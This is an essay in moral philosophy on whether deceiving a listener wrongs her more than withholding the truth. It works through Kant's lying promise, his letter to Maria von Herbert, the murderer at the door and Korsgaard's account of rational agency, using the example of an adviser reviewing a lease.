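# Why deceiving a listener may wrong her more than withholding the truth: arguments from rational agency

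## Lying, deceiving and withholding, and the argument that separates them

Deceiving a listener means causing her to believe something false, while withholding the truth means not telling her something one knows. Moral philosophers disagree about whether these differ in themselves or only in their usual effects. Many who follow Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, think they differ in themselves because a deceiver takes over or corrupts another person's reasoning, while someone who stays silent leaves it alone. Other Kantians argue that the same respect for a person's capacity to reason also counts against much silence. The question also arises for AI systems, which many people now consult where they would once have asked a human adviser.

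The dispute concerns what the speaker does to the listener. This is separate from how burdensome speaking up would have been and from the resulting harm, since silence can do as much harm as a lie.

### The lease

Ana is about to sign a two-year lease on a flat and asks an adviser to check the rent. The figure is correct. While reading, the adviser sees a clause that lets the landlord end the lease at a month's notice. Ana has not noticed it and takes for granted that she can stay for two years. The adviser might do any of the following:

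- tell her "he cannot end it early", which is a lie;
- tell her "it runs for two years", which is a half-truth;
- confirm the rent and say nothing more, which is withholding;
- refuse to answer, if Ana goes on to ask about early termination.

The adviser could also mention the clause. But whether the adviser lies, tells a half-truth or stays silent, Ana may sign with the same false belief and lose the flat in the same month. If the lie wrongs her more than the silence does, the result cannot explain why. Effort cannot explain it either, because a warning and a lie each take one sentence.

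### What the terms mean

Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. The traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires the speaker to address the statement to another person and intend that person to believe it. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the guards happen to find the comrade there and arrest him. Ibbieta has lied without deceiving anyone about where the comrade was.

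Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. A student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows she cheated may not expect the dean to believe her, yet it seems natural to call her denial a lie. Seana Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, holds that a liar intentionally represents as true something she does not believe, whether or not she hopes to mislead anybody. Both definitions require the liar to represent something as true, so ordinary silence is not a lie. Don Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, allows an exception when the context makes silence a way of communicating something.

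Deceiving, by contrast, requires success. If Ana disbelieves the adviser's lie, the adviser has lied to her but not deceived her. Deceiving also doesn't require words. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday to catch a thief. Someone who deceives by staged evidence like this arranges what the other person will see and lets her draw the false conclusion herself. The adviser could deceive Ana this way by handing her a copy of the lease without the page on termination.

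Many philosophers reserve the word "deceive" for intentional cases, but Shiffrin judges deception by its effect on the listener, so a careless speaker can deceive too. A speaker can also deceive someone by sustaining a false belief she already has. According to the test reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens when she would have given up the belief but for the deceiver's act. If Ana has begun to wonder about early termination and the adviser's lie reassures her, the lie deceives her even though she was already mistaken. It is much less clear whether an adviser who merely fails to correct the mistake deceives her.

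A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but Mary went on a date with him the night before. "It runs for two years" misleads Ana in the same way. The lease does have a two-year term, and Ana herself draws the false conclusion that nobody can end it early.

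Philosophers disagree about whether a half-truth is any better than a lie. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, Alex Barber (2019) sets out the philosopher Jennifer Saul's case that it is not. She thinks someone with good reason to mislead may as well lie outright, because careful wording gains nothing morally. Barber agrees that lying is not a special category, but he thinks a wider category is. Someone who wants to persuade a neighbour that there are foxes about can say so, remark "I never realised we have foxes", or scatter the neighbour's rubbish over his lawn during the night. Both remarks express a falsehood and so abuse the practice of telling people things, whereas the rubbish merely causes a false belief. The comparison with withholding does not depend on settling this dispute, because all three methods deceive the neighbour if they work.

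A speaker withholds when she doesn't tell a listener something she knows. Kant calls this reticence. Everybody withholds most of what they know from most of the people they meet, so it would be strange to treat every case of withholding as a wrong that needs an excuse. A speaker volunteers information when she tells a listener something the listener did not ask for, as the adviser would by bringing up the clause.

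Refusing to answer is a way of withholding the truth openly. If Ana asks whether the landlord can end the lease early and the adviser says "I would rather not go into that", she still has not heard about the clause. But she knows her question is unanswered, so she can read the lease again or ask someone else. In *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, Donald Wilson favors refusal over deception for a related reason. Even when he would ultimately permit deceiving someone to save her from serious harm to herself, he thinks one should first decline to answer and explain why, so that she has a chance to respond. He adds that refusal sometimes fails because the listener may take it as confirming what she already hoped.

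To wrong someone is to do a wrong that she in particular can complain about. Christine Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, compares the liar to a person who steals a voter's registration card and votes in her place. The thief may plead that he chose the candidate she would have chosen anyway. That might soften her anger, but he has still wronged her, even if the election result doesn't change, because the vote was hers. Other citizens can object to the fraud, but only she can complain that he made her decision for her.

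Some wrongs give the listener no such complaint. Barber quotes a lecture in which Kant says of lying to a man who has lied to him, "I do him no wrong", but adds that the lie still violates "the right of mankind". So an argument that lying is wrong doesn't by itself show that lying to Ana wrongs her.

### Three Kantian ideas

*Rational agency* is the capacity to form beliefs, choose ends and act on one's own reasons. Ana exercises it when she weighs the rent against the length of the lease and decides to sign. Philosophers often call it autonomy when they want to stress that a person governs her own life. On Korsgaard's account, respecting it means treating a person as someone whose own reason controls, and ought to control, what she believes and does. She need not be especially good at reasoning, just as, Korsgaard points out, a citizen does not lose her vote because she has poor judgment.

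The *Formula of Humanity* is Kant's principle that one must always treat persons as ends too, and never merely as means. Because of the word "merely", the principle permits some uses of other people as means. Ana uses the adviser to check her lease, and the adviser may use Ana to earn a fee, and neither has anything to object to. An end, in this principle, is something one must not act against, rather than a result one tries to produce. According to Rae Langton's *Duty and Desolation* (1992), one treats a person merely as a means by blocking her ability to form her own ends and act on them, for instance by making it impossible for her to agree to what one is really doing.

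*Perfect duties*, such as the duty to keep promises, require or forbid particular acts. *Imperfect duties* require a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leave her some latitude in how to serve it. Someone who helps one neighbour and not another may have done all that this duty asks, but someone who never helps anybody has not. Such latitude does not by itself make a duty minor.

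### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument needs three premises:

1. Deceiving works through the listener's reasoning in a way she has not authorised.
2. Withholding leaves her reasoning as it was.
3. Interfering with someone's reasoning wrongs her more than failing to assist it.

It follows that, other things equal, deceiving a listener wrongs her more than withholding the truth from her.

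The way philosophers define deception supports the first half of premise 1. Suppose Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain. Several of the writers the encyclopedia cites deny that Andrew has deceived him. But if Andrew writes a book of bogus proofs and Ben reads and believes it, Andrew has deceived him. The difference is that Ben now reaches the false belief by his own thinking, from evidence. In a note comparing lies with force, Korsgaard similarly observes that a lie would not work on a being without reason, so the liar uses his victim's reason rather than merely ignoring it. She thinks this arguably makes lying the deeper violation of autonomy, though force carries a risk of injury that lying does not.

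But honest speech also works through the listener's reasoning. An adviser who tells Ana about the clause also changes her mind, and perhaps her plans. So the premise depends on what she has authorised. When Ana asks a question, she lets the adviser's answer count as evidence about the lease, but she doesn't let the adviser choose whatever words will produce a useful belief in her, true or not. People sometimes give that wider permission. A poker player accepts that the other players will bluff, so a bluff does not wrong her.

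Premise 2 is most plausible when the adviser confirms the rent and says nothing more. Ana then has the same evidence about termination as she had before, and any conclusion she draws from it is her own. But listeners also reason from silence. If Ana thinks that anyone who had read the lease would have warned her about so bad a clause, the adviser's silence becomes misleading evidence. A defender can answer by limiting the premise to silences that give the listener no false belief. This makes the premise safer, but the conclusion then covers fewer cases.

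Kantians can support premise 3 by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Interfering with another's reasoning breaks a perfect duty, while the duty to help people reason well is imperfect and leaves the speaker some choice about whom to inform and of what. Shiffrin gives a reason to allow that choice: speakers do not owe their listeners complete openness, because a free thinker needs privacy and control over what she reveals. The premise is only comparative, so it allows that withholding may wrong Ana too. It also concerns only reasoning as such, not special agreements. If the adviser had agreed to look out for bad terms, silence would break that agreement and give Ana a further complaint.

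A sceptic may ask why the method should matter if Ana ends up equally mistaken. Saul asks this about lies and half-truths, and one could ask it about silence too. Barber replies that method sometimes does matter. Someone who wants a neighbour's seldom-used bicycle can ask for it or take it at night, and taking it is worse even if the motive and the outcome are the same. This example shows only that a difference in method can matter, so the three premises are still needed to explain why the difference between deceiving and withholding does.

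Kant provides material for premises 1 and 2 in his discussion of lying promises and in a letter that distinguishes reticence from dishonesty. Korsgaard defends premise 1, but she also thinks that a person who asks for the truth about his own life should be told it unless there is evidence that he cannot reason competently. Shiffrin separates lies from silence without relying on premise 1, because she thinks a lie wrongly undermines rational trust in what people say even if the listener doesn't believe it.

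Langton denies premise 2. She sees no principled distinction between lies and reticence, since either can deceive. Mahon (2006), in *Kant and Maria von Herbert*, defends a limited form of the premise against her, arguing that letting someone remain ignorant need not deceive him. Fallis challenges the premise again by classing half-truths and "lies of omission" together as deceptive omissions, which he thinks can mislead as badly as outright lies.

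The remaining challenge is to premise 3. Japa Pallikkathayil weakens it by bringing deceiving and withholding under a single "duty of doxastic concern", which requires treating another person's interest in true beliefs as a source of reasons. Wilson still regards manipulation as particularly serious, but he denies that it differs in kind from careless or deliberate neglect of what others need to know. On his account, the duty of truthfulness includes volunteering relevant information.

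## Kant on lying promises and on keeping one's thoughts back

### The lying promise

Kant's main example of deceiving another person is a man in need of money who asks for a loan and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant uses it to illustrate the Formula of Humanity. Kant argues that the borrower treats the lender merely as a means because the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with my way of conducting myself toward him" and so cannot share the end of the action.

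The lender cannot share the borrower's end because he does not know what it is. The borrower wants to keep the money, but he needs the lender to decide to hand it over, and the lender will do so only if he expects to get it back. As Langton describes it, the lender agrees to "giving the man temporary use of my money", when he is in fact giving the man permanent use of it. Nobody has asked him for permanent use, so he can neither agree to it nor refuse.

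For Kant, what the lender "cannot" do depends on the choice he is given, not on what he would have wanted. Even a lender who would gladly have given the man the money cannot make a gift of it, because the lie makes him think he is making a loan.

An honest borrower may also have ends that the lender doesn't know, such as what he wants the money for. If ignorance of any such end turned the lender into a mere means, Kant's argument would condemn ordinary reticence along with lying. A defender of the argument can reply that the honest borrower's lender still knows that he is making a loan, and can ask about its purpose or decline, whereas a lying promise leaves the lender mistaken about his own act. But this reply does not justify every silence, because a borrower might also cause that mistake by keeping quiet, as Langton argues.

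Earlier in the *Groundwork*, Kant gives a different argument against the same promise. If everyone in distress could promise whatever he liked with no intention of keeping it, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as "vain pretense". So the borrower depends on a practice that could not survive if his policy were a universal law, and he wants other people to keep their promises while he makes an exception for himself. This is a good objection to the borrower, but it would be the same whoever the lender was. It doesn't explain why this lender has a complaint of his own, as the argument from the Formula of Humanity does.

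It is harder to say how far that argument applies beyond promises. Jens Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*, notes that the *Groundwork* example concerns lying promises, not lying as such. The borrower also takes the lender's property, and Kant says that the conflict with humanity is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and possessions. If Ana's adviser lies about the lease to earn a commission when she signs, the case is close to Kant's, because her signature serves an end that the adviser has hidden from her. The case of a man who invents a distinguished career to impress a stranger on a train is less like Kant's, since he wants nothing from the stranger except to be believed. Korsgaard extends the argument to such cases by treating what to believe as a decision that belongs to the listener.

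### The letter to Maria von Herbert

Kant contrasted lying with reticence in a private letter, drafted in the spring of 1792, to Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied his philosophy closely. She had written to him in August 1791, after she confessed a "long drawn out lie" to a man she loved and his love vanished. She asked Kant either to damn her or to comfort her.

Kant writes that love and friendship ideally call for two people to share their thoughts completely. But he adds that even intimate friends keep some thoughts to themselves, and that we cannot expect full frankness of anyone, because everyone fears that others would despise him if he revealed himself completely. Kant insists that this reticence is very different from dishonesty. What the reticent man says "is true, but not the whole truth", while the dishonest man says something he knows to be false.

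Ana's adviser is reticent in this sense when he confirms the rent but leaves out the clause. Kant's excuse for reticence fits him much less well, because it concerns thoughts about oneself that a person hides for fear of contempt. The adviser's silence is about a clause in someone else's lease and does not protect him in that way, so a Kantian needs another reason to excuse it.

Kant's account of the lie also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a lie wrongs the listener. He tells Herbert that a lie can be harmless without being innocent. It seriously violates a duty to oneself, subverts the dignity of humanity in the liar's own person and "attacks the roots of our thinking". He doesn't say that she wronged the man she lied to, yet he takes the man's side and calls his indignation justified. Kant can explain why the man's love cooled, because he thinks love depends on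 esteem for the other person's character. The indignation is harder to explain if the only duty Herbert broke was one she owed to herself, since people are normally indignant about what someone has done to them.

When Herbert wrote again in January 1793, she described the lie as "keeping something back out of consideration for the friendship". So it is not obvious whether, by Kant's distinction, she had lied or only kept her thoughts back.

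### How Kant's reasons changed

In the letter, Kant bases the wrong of lying on a duty to oneself, which is a different ground from the one in the *Groundwork*. Timmermann's *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (February 2025) sets out three grounds that Kant used at different times: a tacit contract in the 1770s, a duty to oneself in the 1790s, and a wrong to humanity in an essay of 1797.

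In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant held that a lie breaks a tacit social contract meant to let people exchange information. This view left room for untruths that were not lies. Writers of the period called an innocent untruth a *falsiloquium* and a wrongful one a *mendacium*. According to the summary of Timmermann's chapter *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness* (2025), Kant accepts the distinction in the early lectures and rejects it in his later publications. Ian Proops and Roy Sorensen, in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies*, discuss an example from a student's notes on the lectures. A man grabs the speaker by the throat and demands information, and the speaker answers falsely. Kant does not count the answer as a lie, because both know that the speaker will hold the information back and so the man cannot be deceived.

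Kant's remark about lying to a liar, which Barber quotes, suggests that at least in such cases the complaint belongs to people in general, rather than to the listener as a party to a tacit contract.

By the 1790s Kant treated truthfulness as a duty without exceptions that speakers owe to themselves. He developed this view in the Doctrine of Virtue (1797), the ethical part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. Stefano Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*, contrasts it with the *Groundwork*, where lying is a way of acting towards others. Bacin finds two arguments in the later text. The first is the traditional complaint that a liar perverts the natural purpose of speech, which is to communicate thoughts. The second, which Bacin thinks Kant mainly relies on, concerns insincerity. The liar misrepresents himself and acts on a principle that he could not admit to his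 own conscience. One of Kant's examples is a person who finds no belief in a divine judge in himself but professes one because doing so might prove useful. He professes it only in his thoughts, so the lie needs no human listener.

Langton finds the argument from the purpose of speech less plausible than Herbert's own view that one owes honesty to a friend. Even if the argument from insincerity succeeds, it shows only what liars do to themselves. It would explain why the adviser should not lie, but not why Ana should resent the lie.

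The periods in Kant's thinking about lying overlap somewhat. Bacin notes that Kant had already suggested a self-regarding view of lying in lectures before the *Groundwork*, though he developed it only later. The *Groundwork*, with its argument about the lender, falls between the account based on a tacit contract and the one based on a duty to oneself.

Kant's definition of lying changed too. Proops and Sorensen argue that for most of his career he required an intention to deceive, but that he had dropped this requirement by his 1797 essay, which defines a lie as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person. This matters for the comparison with withholding because, if a speaker can lie without intending to deceive anyone, the wrong common to all lies cannot be that they give listeners false beliefs.

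### The murderer's question

Kant wrote the 1797 essay to answer the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant had claimed that "a German philosopher" considered it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. Constant thought this absurd. He argued that we have a duty to tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

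In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant accepts the view as his own and defends it. He thinks the phrase "a right to the truth" is meaningless, because truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another. He concedes that a false answer does no wrong to a man who unjustly forces the speaker to answer, but he thinks it wrongs "men in general", because the liar does what he can to discredit declarations and so deprive all rights based on contracts of their force. In *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, a review of Timmermann's book, Carmen Sánchez Polo (2026) explains this by distinguishing a material wrong, which violates an individual's right, from a formal wrong, which violates a more abstract right belonging to humanity.

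Kant also separates wronging someone from harming him. If the householder answers truthfully and the murderer finds his victim, the truth has harmed the friend, but Kant calls this an accident and denies that the householder has wronged him. If the householder instead lies and says the friend is not in the house, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the murderer leaves and kills him in the street, Kant would hold the householder responsible for the death.

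Few readers have found the essay convincing. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who had published it in 1750. Ivan Ivashchenko (2026), in *Kant and the Lie as a Threat to Human Epistemic and Moral Autonomy*, quotes Michaelis's warning that the downfall of the human race would follow if contracts lost their force. A lie to a murderer seems very unlikely to make anyone doubt a contract. Kant would answer that he objects to the principle of allowing exceptions, whatever effect a single lie has. Thomas Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks the position is beyond saving, but he values the essay for showing that Kant regarded truthfulness as a necessary condition of a state governed by law. Even on that reading, a lie to the murderer does not wrong him in particular.

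Kant would not object to the householder keeping quiet if he could. Timmermann stresses that the householder has no duty to volunteer where his friend is, and that silence would be harmless as well as effective. But Kant limits the question to statements the speaker cannot avoid. The householder must say yes or no because, as Timmermann explains, the murderer threatens to kill him too if he does not answer. *Wie lautet die formale Rechtspflicht zur Wahrhaftigkeit* (2025), a German article on the wording of the duty, treats this restriction as essential and interprets the legal duty Kant defends as covering only necessary statements.

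Earlier versions of the example show why Kant had to rule silence out. Augustine tells of a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers and told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man. Augustine then supposes that the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place. Refusing to answer would be like pointing to it, so he recommends saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." Kant's householder cannot use this reply either, because he has to say yes or no.

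So the essay separates lying from withholding. It forbids a false answer even to a murderer but leaves the householder free to say nothing whenever he can. Kant's reason is that lying wrongs humanity, not that it wrongs the listener. Of the grounds he gives, only the one in the lying promise clearly shows that a liar wrongs the person he speaks to. A Kantian who thinks the adviser's lie wrongs Ana has to argue from that example, because the duty to oneself and the wrong to humanity would be the same whoever was listening.

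### The strict duty not to lie and the wide duty to help

Kant also distinguishes lying from withholding by the kind of duty each one involves. In the *Groundwork* he separates strict duties from wide ones by asking what happens when a person's policy becomes a universal law. Making lying promises breaks a strict duty because promising would disappear if everyone did it, so the policy cannot exist as a universal law. Never helping anyone breaks a wide duty because, although everyone could follow that policy, Kant thinks a rational person could not will such a world without contradicting himself.

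The Formula of Humanity produces the same division. Humanity could survive, Kant writes, if nobody contributed to others' happiness but nobody intentionally took anything away from it. Such people would agree with humanity as an end only negatively, because positive agreement requires each person to try, as far as he can, to further the ends of others. Kant does not mention giving people information here, but telling Ana about the clause furthers her ends, so the duty to tell her seems to be part of this wide duty of beneficence.

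Every lying promise therefore violates a duty, whatever else the borrower does for the lender, but a single silence need not, because the wide duty leaves the speaker latitude about whom to inform, of what and when. That latitude does not cover indifference, so if Ana's adviser says nothing because he does not care about her plans, he has failed in the wide duty even though he has not lied. The words "as far as he can" suggest that Kant did not intend to allow much latitude.

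An uninformed listener also has, in one sense, a weaker claim than a deceived lender. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English version of the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant says that others can force a person to perform an action but cannot force him to have an end, because only he can adopt an end for himself. Since beneficence consists in making other people's ends one's own, nobody has a right to compel it. The uninformed listener may still have a complaint, because someone can have good reason to resent another's indifference without being entitled to force him to care.

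The strictness of a duty also doesn't determine who can complain when someone breaks it. In the Doctrine of Virtue, the duty not to lie is a perfect duty, the strictest kind, but the liar owes it to himself. The argument from rational agency must therefore show not only that lying breaks a perfect duty while withholding neglects an imperfect one, but also that the perfect duty is owed to the listener.

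Kant rules out bringing the listener back in on the grounds that lies harm her. In a passage that Timmermann quotes from the same book, he says that someone who argues for truthfulness from the harm that lies cause to others has proved "a duty of benevolence, not one of truthfulness". If he is right, grounding the wrong of lying in harm to Ana would put it under the same wide duty as failing to tell her about the clause, and the asymmetry between lying and withholding would disappear. Kant's argument about the lying promise avoids this difficulty because his complaint there is about how the borrower uses the lender, and it would stand even if the lender never missed the money.

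## Korsgaard: the deceiver makes a decision that belongs to the listener

Kant objects that the lying promise gives the lender no chance to decide about his own money. Korsgaard builds a general account of lying on this objection. She tests it on paternalistic lies, which a speaker tells for the listener's good. Such a lie involves only two people and the liar means well, so if it still wrongs the listener, neither malice nor harm to third parties can be the reason. She leaves aside lies that protect the speaker's privacy, because she is not convinced that they are wrong.

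### Whose decision it is

Korsgaard begins with each person's right to decide what to count as a good life for herself, and to live accordingly, because the life is hers. This right doesn't depend on how well she decides. Korsgaard compares it with trial by jury. Former jurors sometimes report prejudice and muddle, but jurors are still entitled to judge the accused because they represent the community. A paternalistic liar usually thinks he knows better than the listener, and he may be correct. If her right depended on her expertise, she would have no complaint against a liar who did know better.

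From this right Korsgaard reaches her conclusion about lying in roughly four steps:

1. A person has a right to decide whether her own actions will contribute to an end.
2. She can decide this only if she has power over her actions and knows what is going on.
3. Someone who lies to get her to act keeps her from knowing what is going on.
4. He therefore takes the decision out of her hands, whatever she would have decided.

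The last step explains why a lie, like the theft of a vote, can wrong someone who would have agreed anyway. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, adds the case of a lender who sees through a lying promise but hands over the money because he wants the borrower to have it. She argues that even this lender does not accept the false promise. If he says openly that the promise is nonsense, he is making a gift, and if he keeps quiet, he is only pretending to accept it. Either way he has changed what is happening, so she concludes that nobody can assent to a false promise as such. More generally, she holds that an action treats someone merely as a means if it could not be what is really happening once that person knew about it and had the power to stop it.

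Suppose Ana's adviser tells her the landlord "cannot end it early" because he thinks the flat is a bargain and that she worries too much. He may be right that she would have signed even if she had known about the clause. But whether to risk losing her home at a month's notice was her decision, and she never made it, because she thought she was signing for two secure years.

Ana also fails to make that decision when the adviser overlooks the clause himself, but in that case nobody has decided for her, and her complaint, if she has one, is about carelessness. So Korsgaard's argument requires both that Ana did not decide and that the liar decided in her place. Korsgaard's account of responsibility supplies the second condition. Someone who appeals honestly to another person's reason is responsible only for his own part, and what the other person then does is up to her. A liar tries to determine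 her part as well as his own, so he is also responsible for the results.

### The parallel with force

A person needs power and knowledge to decide for herself. Force removes the power and lies remove the knowledge, which is why Korsgaard calls them the most fundamental forms of wrongdoing to others. She therefore allows a paternalistic lie only where paternalistic force would also be justified, as with someone who is severely mentally ill or drunk. She notes that many people lie to a friend who is merely upset, though they would never think of using force on him. Children are an exception because lies that encourage them may build the confidence they will need as adults, but adults also use force on children to an extent that would be outrageous between adults.

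*The Right to Lie* gives a fuller defence of Korsgaard's thought that lying may be a deeper violation than force because a lie uses the victim's own reason. On Kant's view, a rational being is a first cause, who starts a chain of events by deciding to act. A deceiver treats the listener's reason as a link in a chain that he has started. "Your reason is worked, like a machine," Korsgaard writes. She even suggests that kicking the murderer at the door off the porch would be cleaner than lying to him, as long as it did not seriously hurt him, because it would treat him more like a human being.

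Deception is not obviously a deeper wrong than force in every respect. Someone who is forced to act knows it and can protest, whereas a deceived person can't protest until she finds out. But she can often check what she has heard, while a prisoner can do nothing about a locked door. Korsgaard's argument depends only on the claim that lies and force wrong people in the same way, not on which wrong is deeper.

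The parallel also suggests why deceiving might differ from withholding. A passer-by who doesn't help Ana over a wall has not forced her to stay on her side of it. Likewise, an adviser who doesn't give her knowledge has not taken any away. The comparison works for simple failures to help, but it is less useful when the person who stays silent is counting on the listener's ignorance.

### When Korsgaard permits silence

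Korsgaard's clearest statement about withholding concerns a physician who told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the physician decided not to tell the truth about such matters again. Korsgaard objects that the patient may have had good reason to prefer a quick death to a lingering one, and that in any case the decision was his. The news may have made him unable to reason, but the physician would need evidence of that beyond her disagreement with what he did. Korsgaard holds that when someone asks for the truth about his own life, others may withhold it only if they have some evidence of mental incompetence or irrationality.

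This rule does not cover the adviser who confirms the rent and says nothing more, because Ana has not asked about termination. But suppose she asks, and he answers, "I would rather not go into that." He is now withholding a truth about her own life that she has asked for, with no sign that she is incompetent. By Korsgaard's rule he acts wrongly, though he has said nothing false. Korsgaard's reason is the same as her reason against lying. Someone who asks has already decided that she should know, and a speaker who withholds the answer for her own good overrules that decision.

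The rule and her test of possible assent give different results for refusals. A refusal can be exactly what it appears to be even when Ana understands it fully, so it passes the test that a lie fails. Korsgaard's account therefore separates deceiving from not volunteering information more clearly than from refusing to answer.

In her notes to *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard is more favourable to refusals. She thinks that if the murderer announces his real purpose, the householder can only refuse to answer, unless the murderer tries to force an answer. She also remarks that if people regularly asked each other questions without explanation, refusals would have to be common because people would have no other way to maintain privacy. These remarks are compatible with her rule because the questions concern somebody other than the person asking. But many questions concern both the asker and somebody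 else. If the adviser also works for the landlord and has promised him confidentiality, the rule does not settle how much the adviser owes Ana.

Korsgaard also objects to some silence about things the listener hasn't asked about. She says that if you need someone's help with an end of yours, you must "put the facts before her and ask for her contribution". She counts withholding something to be sure of the reaction you want among the everyday ways of controlling people without appealing to their reason. The test of possible assent also rules out any action whose nature and success depend on the other person's ignorance.

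So it matters why the adviser is silent. If he keeps quiet because he will earn a commission when Ana signs, his plan needs her signature and works only while she doesn't know about the clause. It fails the test just as a lie would. If he keeps quiet because he is tired and wants to go home, he gains nothing from her ignorance. He may be neglecting her, but he isn't using her. By Korsgaard's test, then, silence is like lying when the speaker relies on the listener's ignorance to get what he wants.

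In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard also says that morality requires people to share their decisions, and so their knowledge and power, with everyone concerned. Taken broadly, this would oblige even the tired adviser to mention the clause, since the lease concerns Ana more than anyone. But Korsgaard is talking about people who are tempted to manage things alone, and the tired adviser isn't managing anything. Limiting the requirement to such people also fits better with her insistence that one need not always tell the truth. A Kantian could still argue from her account for a good deal of disclosure without changing its basic idea.

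### Agreeing to be deceived

The test of possible assent implies that nobody can consent to a deception, because a lie deceives only someone who doesn't know it is a lie. One objection is that people can consent beforehand. Korsgaard replies with the example of a patient who tells her doctor not to say if she is fatally ill, even if she asks. Korsgaard says this patient has agreed to remain uninformed, not to be deceived. If the patient later asks and the doctor says she is well, the patient can't be certain that the answer is true. If she had agreed to lies in general, it is doubtful that she would still trust the doctor at all.

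If Korsgaard is right, consent also affects withholding and deceiving differently. A person can ask not to be told something and get what she asked for, but agreeing to be deceived gives her a reason to doubt whatever she later hears.

But such an agreement doesn't always defeat itself. Pallikkathayil gives the examples of a clock set fast and of Eric, who asks to be deceived. Suppose a woman who is always late asks her flatmate to put the kitchen clock forward, without telling her when or by how much. One morning, half asleep, she glances at it and falsely believes that it is eight o'clock, as a result of her own request. Korsgaard could answer that the woman agreed to the arrangement but not to this morning's false belief, which she cannot assent to while she has it. But a patient under anaesthetic cannot assent to the surgeon's cuts while they are happening either, and her earlier consent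 still permits them.

Some deceptions seem acceptable even without the listener's agreement. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) describe a soldier returning from Iraq who wants to surprise her husband at the airport. At her request, a friend gets him there by inventing a story about needing his help. Martin and Strudler think this does not wrong the husband, because the friend acts for his sake and does not assume his judgment is faulty. They add that the deception aims at a good he will share and could not have without it. They allow that a man raised on "a steady diet of Kantian fervor" might resent the trick, and that their principle could hardly justify playing it on him.

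This concession suggests that the friend is relying on what this particular husband would accept. That is not enough for Korsgaard, who asks whether a person actually had the chance to decide. She would have to say either that the friend wrongs the husband slightly or that his known tastes can sometimes stand in for his consent. The second answer seems more natural, since it would be odd for him to forgive his friend for the surprise.

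Lawyers face a similar question when parties try to contract out of liability for deception. In *The Law of Deception*, Klass (2018) thinks that respect for autonomy sometimes favours letting them. He thinks the answer should depend on the purpose of the relevant law, the type of deception, and whether courts can reliably tell that the parties really agreed.

The claim that consent to deception is impossible is therefore too strong. But a deceiver usually has no consent, and he can't ask for it at the time without giving himself away. This is enough for the argument from rational agency, whose first premise is only that deceiving works through the listener's reasoning in a way she has not authorised. Ana, for example, has not asked her adviser for comforting falsehoods about leases.

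### Lies that ask nothing of the listener

The man on the train who invents a distinguished career presents another difficulty. If lying is wrong because the liar recruits the listener to an end she hasn't chosen, it is unclear what end he recruits the stranger to.

Korsgaard can reply that respect for a person's autonomy covers her thoughts as well as her actions. In *The Right to Lie* she objects to trying to control another person's reactions, and her examples include tidying up an anecdote and embellishing a story. The man on the train wants admiration, and he gets it without giving the stranger a genuine reason to admire him. One could say that he tricks her into contributing her admiration.

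This reply stretches the comparison with voting. The lender decides whether to lend, but people do not usually decide what to believe in the same way. If a man on a train gives a plausible account of his career and the stranger has no reason to doubt it, she finds that she believes him. It would be more accurate to say that she is entitled to base her beliefs on her own judgment of the evidence, and that he has tampered with the evidence. She still has a complaint, but it is less like that of someone whose vote has been stolen.

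The broader principle also rules out a great deal, including, Korsgaard says, even placing a certain emphasis in order to get a reaction. In a note she raises a problem that troubled Plato. Any argument has to be presented somehow, and a speaker whom the listener admires can hardly avoid influencing her by something besides his reasons. If emphasis can wrong a listener, so can a silence chosen for its effect, and this weakens the contrast between deceiving and withholding.

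Korsgaard's doubts about privacy suggest that a listener doesn't have an equally strong claim over all her beliefs. Someone who lies to a colleague about where she spent the weekend, because she doesn't want to discuss it, controls what the colleague believes, but the lie may be innocent. A listener's claim seems strongest when the belief bears on her own life and choices, as Ana's belief about the lease does. The stranger on the train may well think less of the man, but she has less to complain about than Ana does.

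### Whether a deceiver hijacks the listener's reasoning

If we summarize Korsgaard's complaint as "the deceiver hijacks the listener's reasoning," we could be accusing him of three different things: bypassing her reasoning, feeding it false premises, or subjecting it to his own will.

Bypassing someone's reason means influencing her without engaging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, in which an unnoticed message makes someone buy a drink without deliberating. An ordinary lie doesn't bypass reason in this way, because it depends on the listener's reasoning. Some philosophers say instead that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the adviser's lie better, since he hides that his statement is false and perhaps why he made it, but Ana still reasons from the statement.

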